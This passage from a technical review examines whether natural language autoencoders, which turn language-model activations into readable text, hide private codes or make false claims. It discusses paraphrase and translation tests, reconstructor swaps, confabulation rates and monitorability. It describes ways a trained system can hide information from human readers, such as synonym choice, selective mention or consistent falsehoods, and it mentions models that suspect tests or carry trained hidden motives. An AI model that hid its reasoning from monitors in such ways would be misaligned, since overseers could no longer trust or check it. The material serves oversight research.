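Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leaked information may include misleading shortcuts, such as a habitat in the background, but regards these as a problem for neural networks in general. Koh and colleagues had tested the effect of backgrounds by pasting each bird species onto one kind of scene for training and another for testing. The joint and independent models both misidentified 48 per cent of the birds, compared with 63 per cent for a network without concepts. Joint training kept most of the protection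 that concepts gave, but lost the four-point lead it had over independent training on ordinary photographs. Leaked background detail could explain the lost lead, though Koh and colleagues did not test this.

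## Written explanations of a model's activations, and the test for a hidden code

A concept bottleneck describes an image using only the concepts its designers listed, apart from any extra information that leaks through the scores. Ordinary language has no fixed list of concepts, which makes it an attractive bottleneck when nobody knows in advance what the encoder will need to describe. But it also leaves more room for a private code, because writing a paragraph involves many more choices than producing a row of scores.

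### Headlines as a bottleneck

In *Learning to Encode Text as Human-Readable Summaries using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Wang and Lee (2018) trained an autoencoder whose bottleneck is a short piece of text. In their main experiment, a generator turned the first sentence of a news article into a summary, and a reconstructor tried to recover the sentence from the summary. The summary was much shorter than the sentence, so the generator had to keep the main points. They hoped this would let a network learn to summarize without human-written summaries of the same documents.

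They thought it "very possible" that the two networks would settle on word sequences that only the reconstructor could use, so they added a discriminator, as in CycleGAN. It learned to tell generated summaries from real headlines, which could come from unrelated articles. If the generator repeated a word and broke the grammar, the discriminator's score fell from that word onwards.

The system's output scored 28.1 out of 100 for word overlap with the real headline. Copying the first eight words of the article scored 21.9, and the same generator trained on 3.8 million matched pairs scored 33.2.

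At each position in the summary, the generator gives every word in its vocabulary a probability. When Wang and Lee passed these probabilities straight to the reconstructor, the generator also learned to store information about the article in them, and it became hard to draw meaningful sentences from the generator. A probability of 0.62 for "police" instead of 0.61 can carry information, just as the second decimal place of a concept score can. Wang and Lee solved this by drawing one word at each position and passing on only the words.

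The words themselves could still form a code, because the discriminator checks whether a summary resembles a headline, not whether it fits the article. The fluency reward in the translation game has the same weakness.

### From an activation to text and back

While a language model processes a text, each of its layers holds a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). An activation contains information about the text so far and about what the model is likely to write next, but a person can't read it directly. Researchers had already trained models to answer questions about activations, but only where they knew the right answers from another source. Nobody has a collection of correct explanations for activations in general.

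Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for one by scoring an explanation on how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it. Most of them work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. Their natural language autoencoder, or NLA, uses three copies of one model:

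- The target model supplies the activations, and its weights stay fixed.
- The verbalizer, which is the encoder, receives one activation and writes an explanation of fewer than 500 tokens.
- The reconstructor, which is the decoder, receives only the explanation and produces a list of numbers as close as possible to the activation.

A language model normally converts each token of its input into a list of numbers before the first layer. The verbalizer's instructions contain a placeholder token, and the activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces that token's numbers. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model cut off at the layer the activation came from. It processes the explanation, and a simple learned formula converts its own activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

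If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the explanation and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, training minimizes the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\|h - R(z)\|^2\big]$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|h - \bar{h}\|^2\big]}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average of all activations. Suppose always guessing this average gives a squared error of 0.50, and the reconstructions give 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.7. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1.

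Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective does not require the explanation to be readable, or even related in meaning to what the activation contains. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an account for general readers, describes an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Gibberish would meet that standard if the reconstructor could decode it.

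### A readable start and a penalty for leaving it

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start, which is supervised training on readable examples. They cut texts off at random points and recorded the target model's activation at the last token. They then had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features of each text that a language model would most need in order to predict what comes next. For a passage on Korean history that stops partway through the name "Joseon", the list mentions the unfinished name and the formal style of a chronicle.

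Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these lists from the text without seeing the activations, so they are informed guesses about what the activations contain. The verbalizer learned to write the lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to recover the activations from the lists. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

Reinforcement learning then trains the verbalizer by making explanations with higher rewards more likely. The reward for each explanation is the negative squared error of the activations reconstructed from it. In the same step, gradient descent trains the reconstructor to recover the activations from those explanations. Each network therefore adapts to the other, as in the "sofa" example.

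To keep the explanations readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also penalize the verbalizer for moving away from the word probabilities it started with. Lazaridou and colleagues had used a similar penalty for their captioner, which reduced the drift in its English but didn't stop it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also transformed the reward, which seems to affect readability too. In informal trials without the transformation, training was slower, but the writing was substantially better at the same FVE.

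The NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the score by about the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, a model with openly available weights, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors. The explanations kept the short paragraphs and topic headings of the warm-start examples.

Chalnev independently developed a method closely related to that of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Both use a verbalizer and a reconstructor, a supervised warm start, a reward for reconstruction and a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Chalnev calls the method a cycle-consistent activation oracle because its reward is a form of the cycle consistency used in CycleGAN.

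### What auditors do with the explanations

Anthropic uses NLAs to examine models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the reply's language long before the reply began, and often before any plausible clue in the prompt. This led researchers to find faulty training examples that paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer.

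In a staged test, another model acted as an auditor and tried to discover a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The auditor had no access to the training data that had instilled the motivation. Anthropic reports that auditors succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent without one, even when they had other tools for examining activations.

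These uses rely on the plain meaning of the text. The successes are evidence that the plain meaning contains real information, but the text could still contain a code as well, as in the doctor sentence. An auditor would then miss part of what the explanation conveys to the reconstructor.

### Reordering, paraphrasing and translating

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a code by rewriting the explanations in several ways and measuring how far the FVE fell. This is the same idea as swapping synonyms in the doctor sentence.

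| Change to the explanation | What happens to the meaning | Fall in FVE | Trend over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the bullet points | Stays the same | Small | Does not grow |
| Paraphrase | Stays the same | Small | Does not grow |
| Translate into French | Stays the same | Small | Does not grow |
| Rewrite for coherence | Loses contradictory claims | Substantial | Possibly grows late in training |
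| Summarize in two or three sentences | Loses detail | Substantial | Possibly grows late in training |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of steganography in their NLAs. The French result is the most persuasive, because translation removes any signal in English synonym choice, punctuation or spelling, and disturbs the word order. A code the two networks had developed in English during training would be unlikely to survive translation. The trend also matters, since the fall should grow over time if training were gradually strengthening a code.

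A small fall doesn't mean that the hidden information is negligible, however. Suppose an activation varies equally in 1,000 independent directions and its values follow a bell curve. The least information that could give a particular FVE is then

$$\frac{1000}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{1-\text{FVE}} \text{ bits}$$

An FVE of 0.70 needs about 868 bits and an FVE of 0.72 about 918. The increase of 0.02 therefore takes about 50 bits, more than six times what the doctor sentence could hide. These figures give only a rough sense of scale, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

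The larger falls are harder to interpret. Summarizing an explanation in two sentences removes ordinary information, so the reconstruction would get worse whether or not the discarded details also contained a code. The possible growth late in training could come from a growing code or from explanations that contain more ordinary detail to lose. Worse writing could also cause it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that writing quality declined steadily during training, which would leave a coherence rewrite with more to change.

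A reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer could help separate these possibilities. If its score fell just as far when it received the shortened explanations instead of the originals, the lost information was probably in the plain meaning of the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the reconstructor responds to plain meaning. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet about a carrot, which it normally completed with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese in the explanation of the activation at the end of that line. They then ran both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor, scaled the difference between its two outputs, and added it to the model's activation. The couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

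The edit put the word "mouse" into the explanation, so it might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system instructions said that even numbers earned a reward, and when the user asked for an odd number, the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation led to many more odd answers than a random change to the activation did. The reconstructor therefore uses the ordinary sense of at least some words, though others could still carry a hidden code.

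### Tests by other researchers

Dingeto (2026) repeated the rewriting test in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, using a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. In the table, a score of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means it matches its own activation no better than it matches a different one.

| Change to the explanation | Score | Share of the original score |
|---|---|---|
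| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Mask function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 | 37% |
| Mask content words | 0.04 | 4% |

Dingeto concludes that the reconstructor works from the general meaning, since a code in the wording would break when the wording changed. The paraphrase and synonym results support this, although the missing 11 to 17 per cent could include a small code along with lost nuance. The last row is less informative because masking the content words would also destroy a code made from them, such as "punk" for "child".

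Dingeto also gave the reconstructor the original text that the activation came from, and it scored only 0.27. Dingeto attributes part of the difference from 0.84 to the unfamiliar style of the input and takes the rest as a sign that explanations do more than restate the text. But the target model computed the activation from that text, so the text contained all the necessary information. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, the explanation contains no more information than the text, but more that this reconstructor can use. Since a change of style can lower the score so much, the unfamiliar format may also account for some of the drop in score after summarizing.

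A different kind of test is to exchange the decoder. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anurin gave explanations from one model's verbalizer to another model's reconstructor. The explanations remained usable, but the FVE fell by roughly 20 to 60 per cent of what reinforcement learning had added. For example, if reinforcement learning had raised the FVE from 0.35 to 0.70, it would be between 0.49 and 0.63 after the exchange.

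A reconstructor that had never encountered the code would have failed if the code were wholly private. The loss sets a rough limit on how much of the improvement depended on the original pair, but that portion may not all come from a code, because the two models differ and a good explanation of one model's activation may leave out something specific to the other's.

### Garbled text with a rising score

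In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early runs without a warm start, the explanations degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. The reconstructor was therefore recovering more and more information from text that a person could not understand. Any reader would notice the garbling, unlike the texture in CycleGAN's maps, but people could not read the hidden information in either case.

These runs led the researchers to introduce the warm start. It probably helps because the reconstructor already responds to English descriptions when joint training begins, so a clear and relevant explanation earns more reward than random tokens. Without a warm start, the reconstructor initially responds no better to a description than to other sequences of tokens, and the networks can build on whatever accidental pattern first improves reconstruction.

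The warm start affects where training begins, but the reward still does not measure readability. In the translation game, a good start did not preserve the English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think an NLA would probably turn to steganography eventually "with enough optimization pressure", though they have not seen this in their own runs. Their tests cover only the amount of training they used, so an NLA trained for much longer would need new tests.

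They had also expected that the verbalizer might copy the text that produced the activation. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model's earlier layers, so it could process the copied words much as the target did and arrive at similar numbers. A reader would then learn only what the text said. The explanations do sometimes quote the text, but the limit of 500 tokens prevents the verbalizer from copying a longer text in full.

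### Codes that survive a paraphrase

Neither a faithful paraphrase nor the synonym test would reveal a code hidden in the choice of what to mention, because both keep the topics and claims the same.

Suppose 16 facts about a text are equally reasonable to mention and an explanation has room for four. There are 1,820 ways to choose the four, so the choice can carry almost 11 bits. An encoder could use it to signal something unrelated to the facts, and every explanation would still be true and well written. Paraphrasing, shuffling and translating would not remove the signal, because they keep the same four facts. "Mike has a hat" in Lazaridou and colleagues' game may have been a code of this kind.

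Testing one change at a time can also miss a code that is stored twice. The order of five paragraphs can carry nearly seven bits, and the wording can repeat the same message. Shuffling the paragraphs would leave the copy in the wording, and paraphrasing them without changing their order would leave the copy in the order. Shuffling and paraphrasing the same explanation would remove both copies.

In a much smaller system, Dingeto found codes made of claims. The target models had learned from 120,000 artificial stories, each made by filling in a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the explanation put her at a market with a mirror. Replacing "market" or "mirror" with another word made the reconstruction worse, so the reconstructor was relying on the false words. Such codes appeared in all five runs with ordinary NLA training.

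Any paraphrase that kept the market and the mirror would have preserved the code. Dingeto exposed it by using a different reconstructor that had never been trained on this verbalizer's explanations. With the original reconstructor, 53 to 89 per cent of the coded claims affected the reconstruction, compared with only 8 to 23 per cent with the new one. The true claims still affected the new one's reconstructions, which suggests that it was not simply a worse reconstructor.

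The experiment shows that supervised training on correct descriptions, which these verbalizers also received, is not enough to prevent hidden codes. It doesn't show that larger NLAs contain them, because the stories use a tiny vocabulary and the models are far smaller than Claude.

### Better reconstructions and less useful explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether explanations became more informative as the FVE rose. They used five tests in which they could tell from the input what an activation ought to contain, and scores on all five improved during training. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83 to 86 per cent on a classification test.

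In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that the improvement doesn't always continue. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, using four versions of the method and three runs of each. They kept a warm start and a small penalty for moving away from it. Their tests were closer to an auditor's work. In one, a judge model read explanations of activations from books written between 1700 and 1920 and estimated when each book was written. In another, Qwen answered mathematics problems without writing out any steps, and the judge checked whether the explanation named a plausible method.

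Every score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, the scores for historical period and mathematics declined, even though the reconstruction reward was still improving. Other scores levelled off, including one for whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Two kept rising for most of the training: finding a word the model had learned to keep secret, and naming a concept the researchers had added to its activations.

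Bazzani and Mossing suggest a different reason for each pattern. Where scores levelled off, the activations may not contain any more of the information. Where scores kept rising, reporting the information increases the reward, and the verbalizer is still learning to do so. Where scores fell, the information may be present but contribute little to the reconstruction. Their system limited explanations to 150 tokens, so a detail that reduced the squared error could displace one more useful to an auditor.

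These results can be explained without a hidden code. If the extra detail that helped the reconstructor was in plain English, a reader could have understood it and still learned less about the mathematics. The reconstructor and the judge were also recovering different things, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't give the amount of hidden information. The result does mean that a rising FVE can't replace a direct check of what readers learn.

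In one variant, Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 12 consecutive tokens instead of one and had the reconstructor recover only the last activation. The explanations copied more of the source text, with the longest shared passage averaging 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 in the ordinary version. A separate reconstructor that received just the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, while the full system reached about 0.8. Quotation alone could therefore account for much of the score, even if the explanation described nothing in a form a reader could use. The variant still did about as well as the ordinary NLA on most of the auditing tests and better on historical period, so Bazzani and Mossing do not consider the copying a major problem so far.

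## False explanations that reconstruct almost as well as true ones

An NLA can pass the paraphrase test and still make false claims in plain English, because training penalizes a false claim only if it makes the rebuilt activation less accurate.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* summarises an experiment in which Zhang and Turner trained one NLA from the usual warm start and another from deliberately false descriptions.

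### A warm start made of falsehoods

Zhang and Turner used the training code released by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, with Qwen2.5-7B as the target model. For the false warm start, Claude identified the features of each text that it would normally describe, then wrote something related but false about them. One text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, Latin American textile pictures, and stopped at the word "wheat". Claude wrote that arpilleras came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages and that "barley" had to come next in a list of exactly seven grains. It correctly quoted "wheat" as the last word, and it almost always got the ending right in its other false descriptions too.

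To measure accuracy, Zhang and Turner ran both NLAs on 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split each explanation into claims and scored each claim from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Zhang and Turner call a claim that fits the text "plausible" rather than true, because nobody knows exactly what the activation represents.

| | Plausible warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after supervised training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
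| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two rows show that a large gap in FVE between the two systems almost closed. They don't show how much reinforcement learning improved either system, because the figures after supervised training appear to come from giving the reconstructor Claude's own descriptions, while the later figures are for the complete NLA. The remaining gap of 0.02 may not be meaningful, since another ordinary NLA reached only 0.67 in a later, quicker experiment.

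Reinforcement learning made the false-start NLA very slightly more accurate and the ordinary NLA much less accurate, but the ordinary NLA still ended with about eleven times the share of plausible claims. The warm start affected the truth of the explanations far more than it affected the quality of the reconstruction.

The percentages are less reliable than the comparison. For a text about exercise that broke off at "exer", both NLAs wrote about exercise and quoted "exer" correctly, though the false-start NLA called the text a book. Such partly correct answers are hard to reconcile with an average of 0.7 per cent, especially as the judge was told to give partial credit generously. It may have rejected whole claims because of one wrong detail. *On the Monitorability* points out that the experiment did not address whether an AI judge is a valid measure of plausibility. The experiment also used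 one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in the released configuration, and Zhang and Turner published it as an online post without peer review.

### Why training removed Carthage

In another run, Zhang and Turner ended every warm-start description with a saying of the Roman senator Cato the Elder, "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". The verbalizer learned to add the sentence to every explanation, but stopped completely within the first 100 of the 780 rounds of reinforcement learning.

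They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the descriptions, for example by comparing the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 rounds, 9 per cent of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 rounds 0.6 per cent did. At the end, two in 1,000 did, one of which referred to Carthage College, and neither expressed affection for the city.

A sentence that appears in every explanation gives the reconstructor no information about which activation to rebuild, and it takes up some of the 150 tokens allowed for each explanation. Replacing it with words that vary with the activation reduces the loss. The metaphors carried some information, but plainer wording could convey it in fewer tokens.

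A false claim can be as informative as a true one if it varies with the activation. Suppose texts are equally likely to be about baking, football, tax or gardening, and the verbalizer writes "football" for baking, "tax" for football, "gardening" for tax and "baking" for gardening. Every description is false, but a reconstructor that has learned the substitutions can identify the topic every time. Each description conveys two bits, as a true one would, so training for reconstruction does not penalize the errors.

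### A few true words or consistent falsehoods

Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations for the high FVE of the false-start NLA. One is that a few true elements, above all the quoted last word, account for most of it. An activation comes from a single token, so naming that token should help to reconstruct the activation. In earlier work, deleting the final paragraph of a typical three-paragraph explanation, the one about the last token, ruined the reconstruction, while deleting the other two hardly affected it.

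Zhang and Turner therefore trained an NLA using only the last paragraphs of Claude's ordinary descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 rounds, close to the full version's 0.70, so an NLA can perform nearly as well without the opening paragraphs. But besides the last word, a last paragraph also includes claims about what the word is part of and what should follow. In the false descriptions, those claims were mostly wrong but could still have helped the reconstructor.

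Their other explanation is that the falsehoods vary systematically with the text. They compare this to subliminal learning, in which one model passes a preference to another through seemingly unrelated numbers. The variation could be a private code, such as writing "football" when the text is about baking. It could also consist of near misses, such as saying that a photograph of Lisbon shows Porto, which would help any decoder with the same general knowledge.

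Keeping the quoted last words and replacing everything else with claims from another text's explanation would help decide between the two accounts. If the FVE barely fell, the true words would account for most of the reconstruction. If it fell sharply, giving the original false explanations to the ordinary NLA's reconstructor could help distinguish near misses from a private code, much as Dingeto's exchange of reconstructors did.

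A quick follow-up experiment tried another unusual warm start, training the verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. A reconstructor given the exact quotation scored 0.81, but the verbalizer quoted so badly that the complete system scored only 0.19. After reinforcement learning, the system scored 0.67, the same as an ordinary NLA trained for comparison. By then the verbalizer was inventing passages in the style of the original. For a text about paleo diet recipes, it wrote about a paleo cookbook, with the wrong details but the right final word fragment, "macaron".

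### True and false claims in explanations of Claude

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already reported that NLA explanations often contain false claims, which they call confabulations. They used the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check each claim against the text. According to Zhang and Turner, Haiku found support for 64 per cent of claims about themes, 28 per cent of those about named entities and 24 per cent of those about details. A typical theme is that a text concerns records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, while a detail might be an alleged quotation.

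These figures are much higher than the 7.6 per cent for Qwen, although the Claude NLA's FVE was only 0.61. A higher FVE therefore need not mean more accurate explanations. The models, texts and judges all differ, so this comparison can't identify the cause of the difference.

Most of the false claims were related to the text. According to one explanation, a text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a historical chronicle. The text was about Korean historical records but did not mention that chronicle. The activation may have contained the general subject but not the title. The verbalizer had learned from detailed descriptions, so it may have filled in a likely title.

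Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor responded differently to true and false claims by deleting claims one at a time and measuring the change in error. Deleting true claims increased the error more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting related falsehoods increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to judge any individual claim reliably.

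This fits both of Zhang and Turner's explanations. True claims contributed more, but some false ones also helped, so removing them would make the reconstruction worse. Training would improve accuracy only if the verbalizer could replace a useful false claim with a true one that helped more. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought the deletion result might suggest that it would fall.

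Other researchers found that explanations became less truthful with training. Besides the fall from 21 to 7.6 per cent in Zhang and Turner's ordinary NLA, Chen (2026) reports in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that standard training adds more and more unsupported details while making explanations more useful for predicting a model's behaviour. The trend may therefore depend on the model and the counting method, but none of these experiments found that ordinary reconstruction training made a normally started NLA more truthful.

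Repetition gives readers a better guide to which claims are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims repeated across several tokens were more often true. They recommend looking for repeated themes and treating specific claims with suspicion. They checked only claims about the text, so nobody knows whether repetition is equally useful for claims about what the model is thinking.

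### Trademark or copyright

*On the Monitorability* relates these errors to a difference between two games. In training, the reconstructor rebuilds one activation from its explanation. No rival explanation appears, so the verbalizer gets no reward for ruling one out. A person checking a model needs to know which of several accounts of an activation is true, which is closer to the picture-naming games, where the receiver chooses between candidates.

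The experiment used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and activations from 40 real conversations. It took each original explanation as the true account and compared it with up to eight alternatives. The reconstructor turned each account $c$ into an activation $R(c)$, which the researcher compared with the original activation $h$:

$$\text{score}(c) = \cos\big(R(c),\, h\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge. Some alternatives were explanations of other conversations. Others were copies of the original explanation in which another language model had changed a claim to something that wasn't in the conversation.

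| Alternative account | How often the original scored higher |
|---|---|
| Explanation of another conversation | 100% (320 of 320) |
| Original with one claim changed | 60.2% |
| Original with one word replaced mechanically | 48–51% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. The result for changed claims comes from 35 conversations and has a 95 per cent interval of 47 to 73 per cent, so it is compatible with guessing. It was still higher than the results for the mechanical replacements, which changed a word without necessarily making a claim false. The reconstructor may therefore be slightly sensitive to whether a claim is true. The prediction before the experiment was the opposite, that fluent falsehoods would be harder to reject than mechanical changes.

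One original explanation made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. A false version changed only "trademark" to "copyright". Across the conversations, a false change of this kind increased the angle between the rebuilt and original activations by an average of 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, so rewording a true explanation reduced reconstruction accuracy more than making one of its claims false.

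The false versions still identified their own activation among 40 candidates 94.9 per cent of the time, against 95.0 per cent for the originals. An explanation can therefore be very good for telling activations apart but nearly useless for deciding whether the user asked about trademarks or copyright.

A private code in the wording is unlikely to explain the failure. Paraphrasing an explanation with an outside model typically did only 2.1 per cent as much damage to the reconstruction as replacing it with another conversation's explanation, and the altered explanations kept at least 96 per cent of the original words. However, about 5 per cent of paraphrases did far more damage, and reading them did not reveal why.

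More seriously, the test assumes that every original explanation was true. If the original claim was already false, replacing it with another falsehood gives the reconstructor no true claim to prefer. Suppose that only 30 per cent of the altered claims were originally true, and that the reconstructor favoured each version equally often when both were false. It would then have to prefer the true claim about 84 per cent of the time to produce the overall figure of 60 per cent. That figure could therefore reflect the verbalizer's errors as much as the reconstructor's insensitivity. Repeating the test with only the original claims that the conversations confirm would show whether it does.

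The test also used a single NLA, and the analysis includes only the 48 per cent of one-claim edits that the judge confirmed had changed the meaning. Every claim was about the conversation, so a person with the transcript could have checked it without an NLA. Claims about the model's plans or intentions remain untested.

### Saying which state it is and what it does

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a philosophical argument about claims of what a model intends. They imagine an explanation in which an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The words help to identify the activation, while the claim about softening bad news describes what it does.

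If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the quoted words alone, deleting the claim about bad news does not make the reconstruction worse. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would matter only if the new words changed the rebuilt activation. Šekrst and Geld conclude that a good reconstruction shows that an explanation contains enough information to recover the activation, but not that it correctly describes the activation's role.

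They contrast this with an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. One of the model's features appeared to represent Texas. When the researchers replaced it with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This change is what we would expect if the feature represented Texas, and a different answer would have been evidence against that interpretation.

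Šekrst and Geld's example assumes that the claim about bad news adds nothing to the reconstruction, which they acknowledge is a limiting case. An activation might encode an intention to soften bad news, and naming that intention should then help to rebuild the activation, while a claim about social class could make the reconstruction worse. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation did change Claude's choice of numbers, so words about a state's significance can affect the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit shows a causal link to the choice but doesn't show whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards one answer.

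They also reinterpret the deletion experiment, arguing that related falsehoods mattered more than unrelated ones because the reconstructor responds to closeness of meaning rather than truth. But a related falsehood often implies something true. Naming the wrong Korean chronicle still indicates that the text is about Korean history, so a reconstructor that responded to true implications would produce the same result.

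Their objection applies more strongly to Anthropic's use of NLAs to detect when a model suspects a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this more often in test transcripts than in real use. The signs also became more common when they strengthened an internal pattern associated with being tested, and tended to become less common when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use. But that state could represent artificial-sounding prompts or the format of a benchmark, in which case the NLA's description of it as suspicion would be wrong. Unlike a false claim about a Korean chronicle, that error can't be corrected by checking the transcript.

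As a remedy, they propose editing the claim about a state's role and running both versions through the reconstructor. If the two rebuilt activations are the same, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If they differ, researchers can add the difference to the model's activation and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts. They also want reports to separate the words that identify a state from the claims about what it does, and to label untested claims as hypotheses.

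### Changing what the reward measures

*On the Monitorability* suggests adding a reward for ranking true explanations above competing false ones. Ordinary training lacks this comparison, but researchers could add it only if they knew which explanations were true. They can check claims about a text, but usually not claims about a model's intentions.

Chen's method, Flow-NLA, instead changes how the reconstruction is scored. An ordinary reconstructor gives one best guess, even when an explanation fits many activations. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and explanation A fits (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally well, while explanation B fits (0, 1) and (0, −1). The best single guess is (0, 0) in both cases, with a squared error of 1. If the real activation is (1, 0), both explanations get the same reward, although only A fits. A score based on probability can distinguish them, because the real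 activation has a probability of one half under A and zero under B.

Flow-NLA estimates a score of this kind with a diffusion model. In tests on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, it kept the gains in usefulness from ordinary training and limited the growth of unsupported claims and bad writing. It would not necessarily remove a consistent falsehood. If the verbalizer always writes "football" for baking, the system can learn that activations from baking texts are probable given "football", and the false description will still get a high score.

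## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table covers the main cases. "Afterwards" means that the decoder learned only once the encoder had stopped changing.

| Case | What training rewarded | What kept the output readable | Decoder trained too? | Where the information was | Test that exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs into street maps | Recovering the photograph | Discriminator trained on real maps | Yes | Faint texture | Noise and JPEG compression |
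| Nucleus masks into cell images | Recovering the mask | Discriminator trained on real cell images | Yes | Faint pattern in the background | Comparing visible nuclei with the recovered mask |
| Naming one of two pictures | Picking the right picture | Nothing | Yes | Symbols that need not refer to objects | Replacing pictures with random numbers |
| Questions about an unseen object | Guessing two attributes | Nothing | Yes | Pairs of symbols for whole objects | Comparing answers to different questions |
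| French into German through English | Correct German | Earlier training in English | Yes | English words with new meanings | Comparison with correct English |
| X-ray grades from concept scores | Correct grades and concepts | Penalty for wrong concept scores | Yes | Graded scores | Comparison with a predictor given the true concept |
| Odd or even digits from "is a 4" and "is a 5" | Correct concepts only | Penalty for wrong concept scores | Afterwards | Graded scores | Using digits for which both answers were always no |
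| Claude's activations into text | Recovering the activation | Warm start and a penalty for leaving it | Yes | Apparently the plain meaning | Paraphrase and translation found no clear code |
| Small story models' activations into text | Recovering the activation | Warm start on correct descriptions | Yes | False claims about the story | A newly trained reconstructor |
| Qwen's activations into text, from a false start | Recovering the activation | Warm start on fluent falsehoods | Yes | Quoted last words, perhaps also the false claims | Checking claims against the text |

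In every case in the table, the decoder learned from the encoder's outputs, so we can't tell from the table whether a covert channel needs a trained decoder. The cases differ most in what kept the output readable.

### Recovery and appearance

Most of these systems minimize a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = R + \lambda A$$

$R$ measures how badly the decoder recovers what it needs, $A$ penalizes outputs that look wrong, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. Suppose a change in the encoder's output lowers $R$ by $g$ and raises $A$ by $c$. The change lowers the total loss whenever

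$$g > \lambda c$$

The argument for expecting covert channels then has four steps:

1. Many different outputs look about equally good, so switching between them costs almost nothing ($c \approx 0$).
2. The decoder recovers more from some of these outputs than from others, or can learn to ($g > 0$).
3. The encoder can learn to produce the more useful version for each input.
4. Doing so lowers the loss, so training tends to move the weights in that direction, whether or not a person could notice the difference.

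$R$ is the same for a visible route and a hidden one, because it depends only on what the decoder recovers. Whether hiding is free therefore depends on $A$, which has a different gap in each case:

- For street maps, $A$ comes from a discriminator that evidently did not penalize the faint texture, although real maps lack it.
- For cell images and translated English, $A$ depends on the output but not on the input. An image with missing nuclei can look real, and a sentence about a "punk" can be fluent. (The translation system trained on the German reward alone had no $A$ at all.)
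- The naming and question games have no $A$, so a code that people could read has no advantage over one they could not.
- For concept scores, $A$ does compare the output with the truth, but a difference in the second decimal place barely changes it.
- For NLAs, $A$ measures how far the wording has moved from what the verbalizer would originally have written. Neither $A$ nor $R$ depends directly on whether a claim is true.

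$R$ can also fail to reward accurate information. Chen shows that under squared error, making an explanation more precise does not increase $R$ if the average of the activations it fits stays the same.

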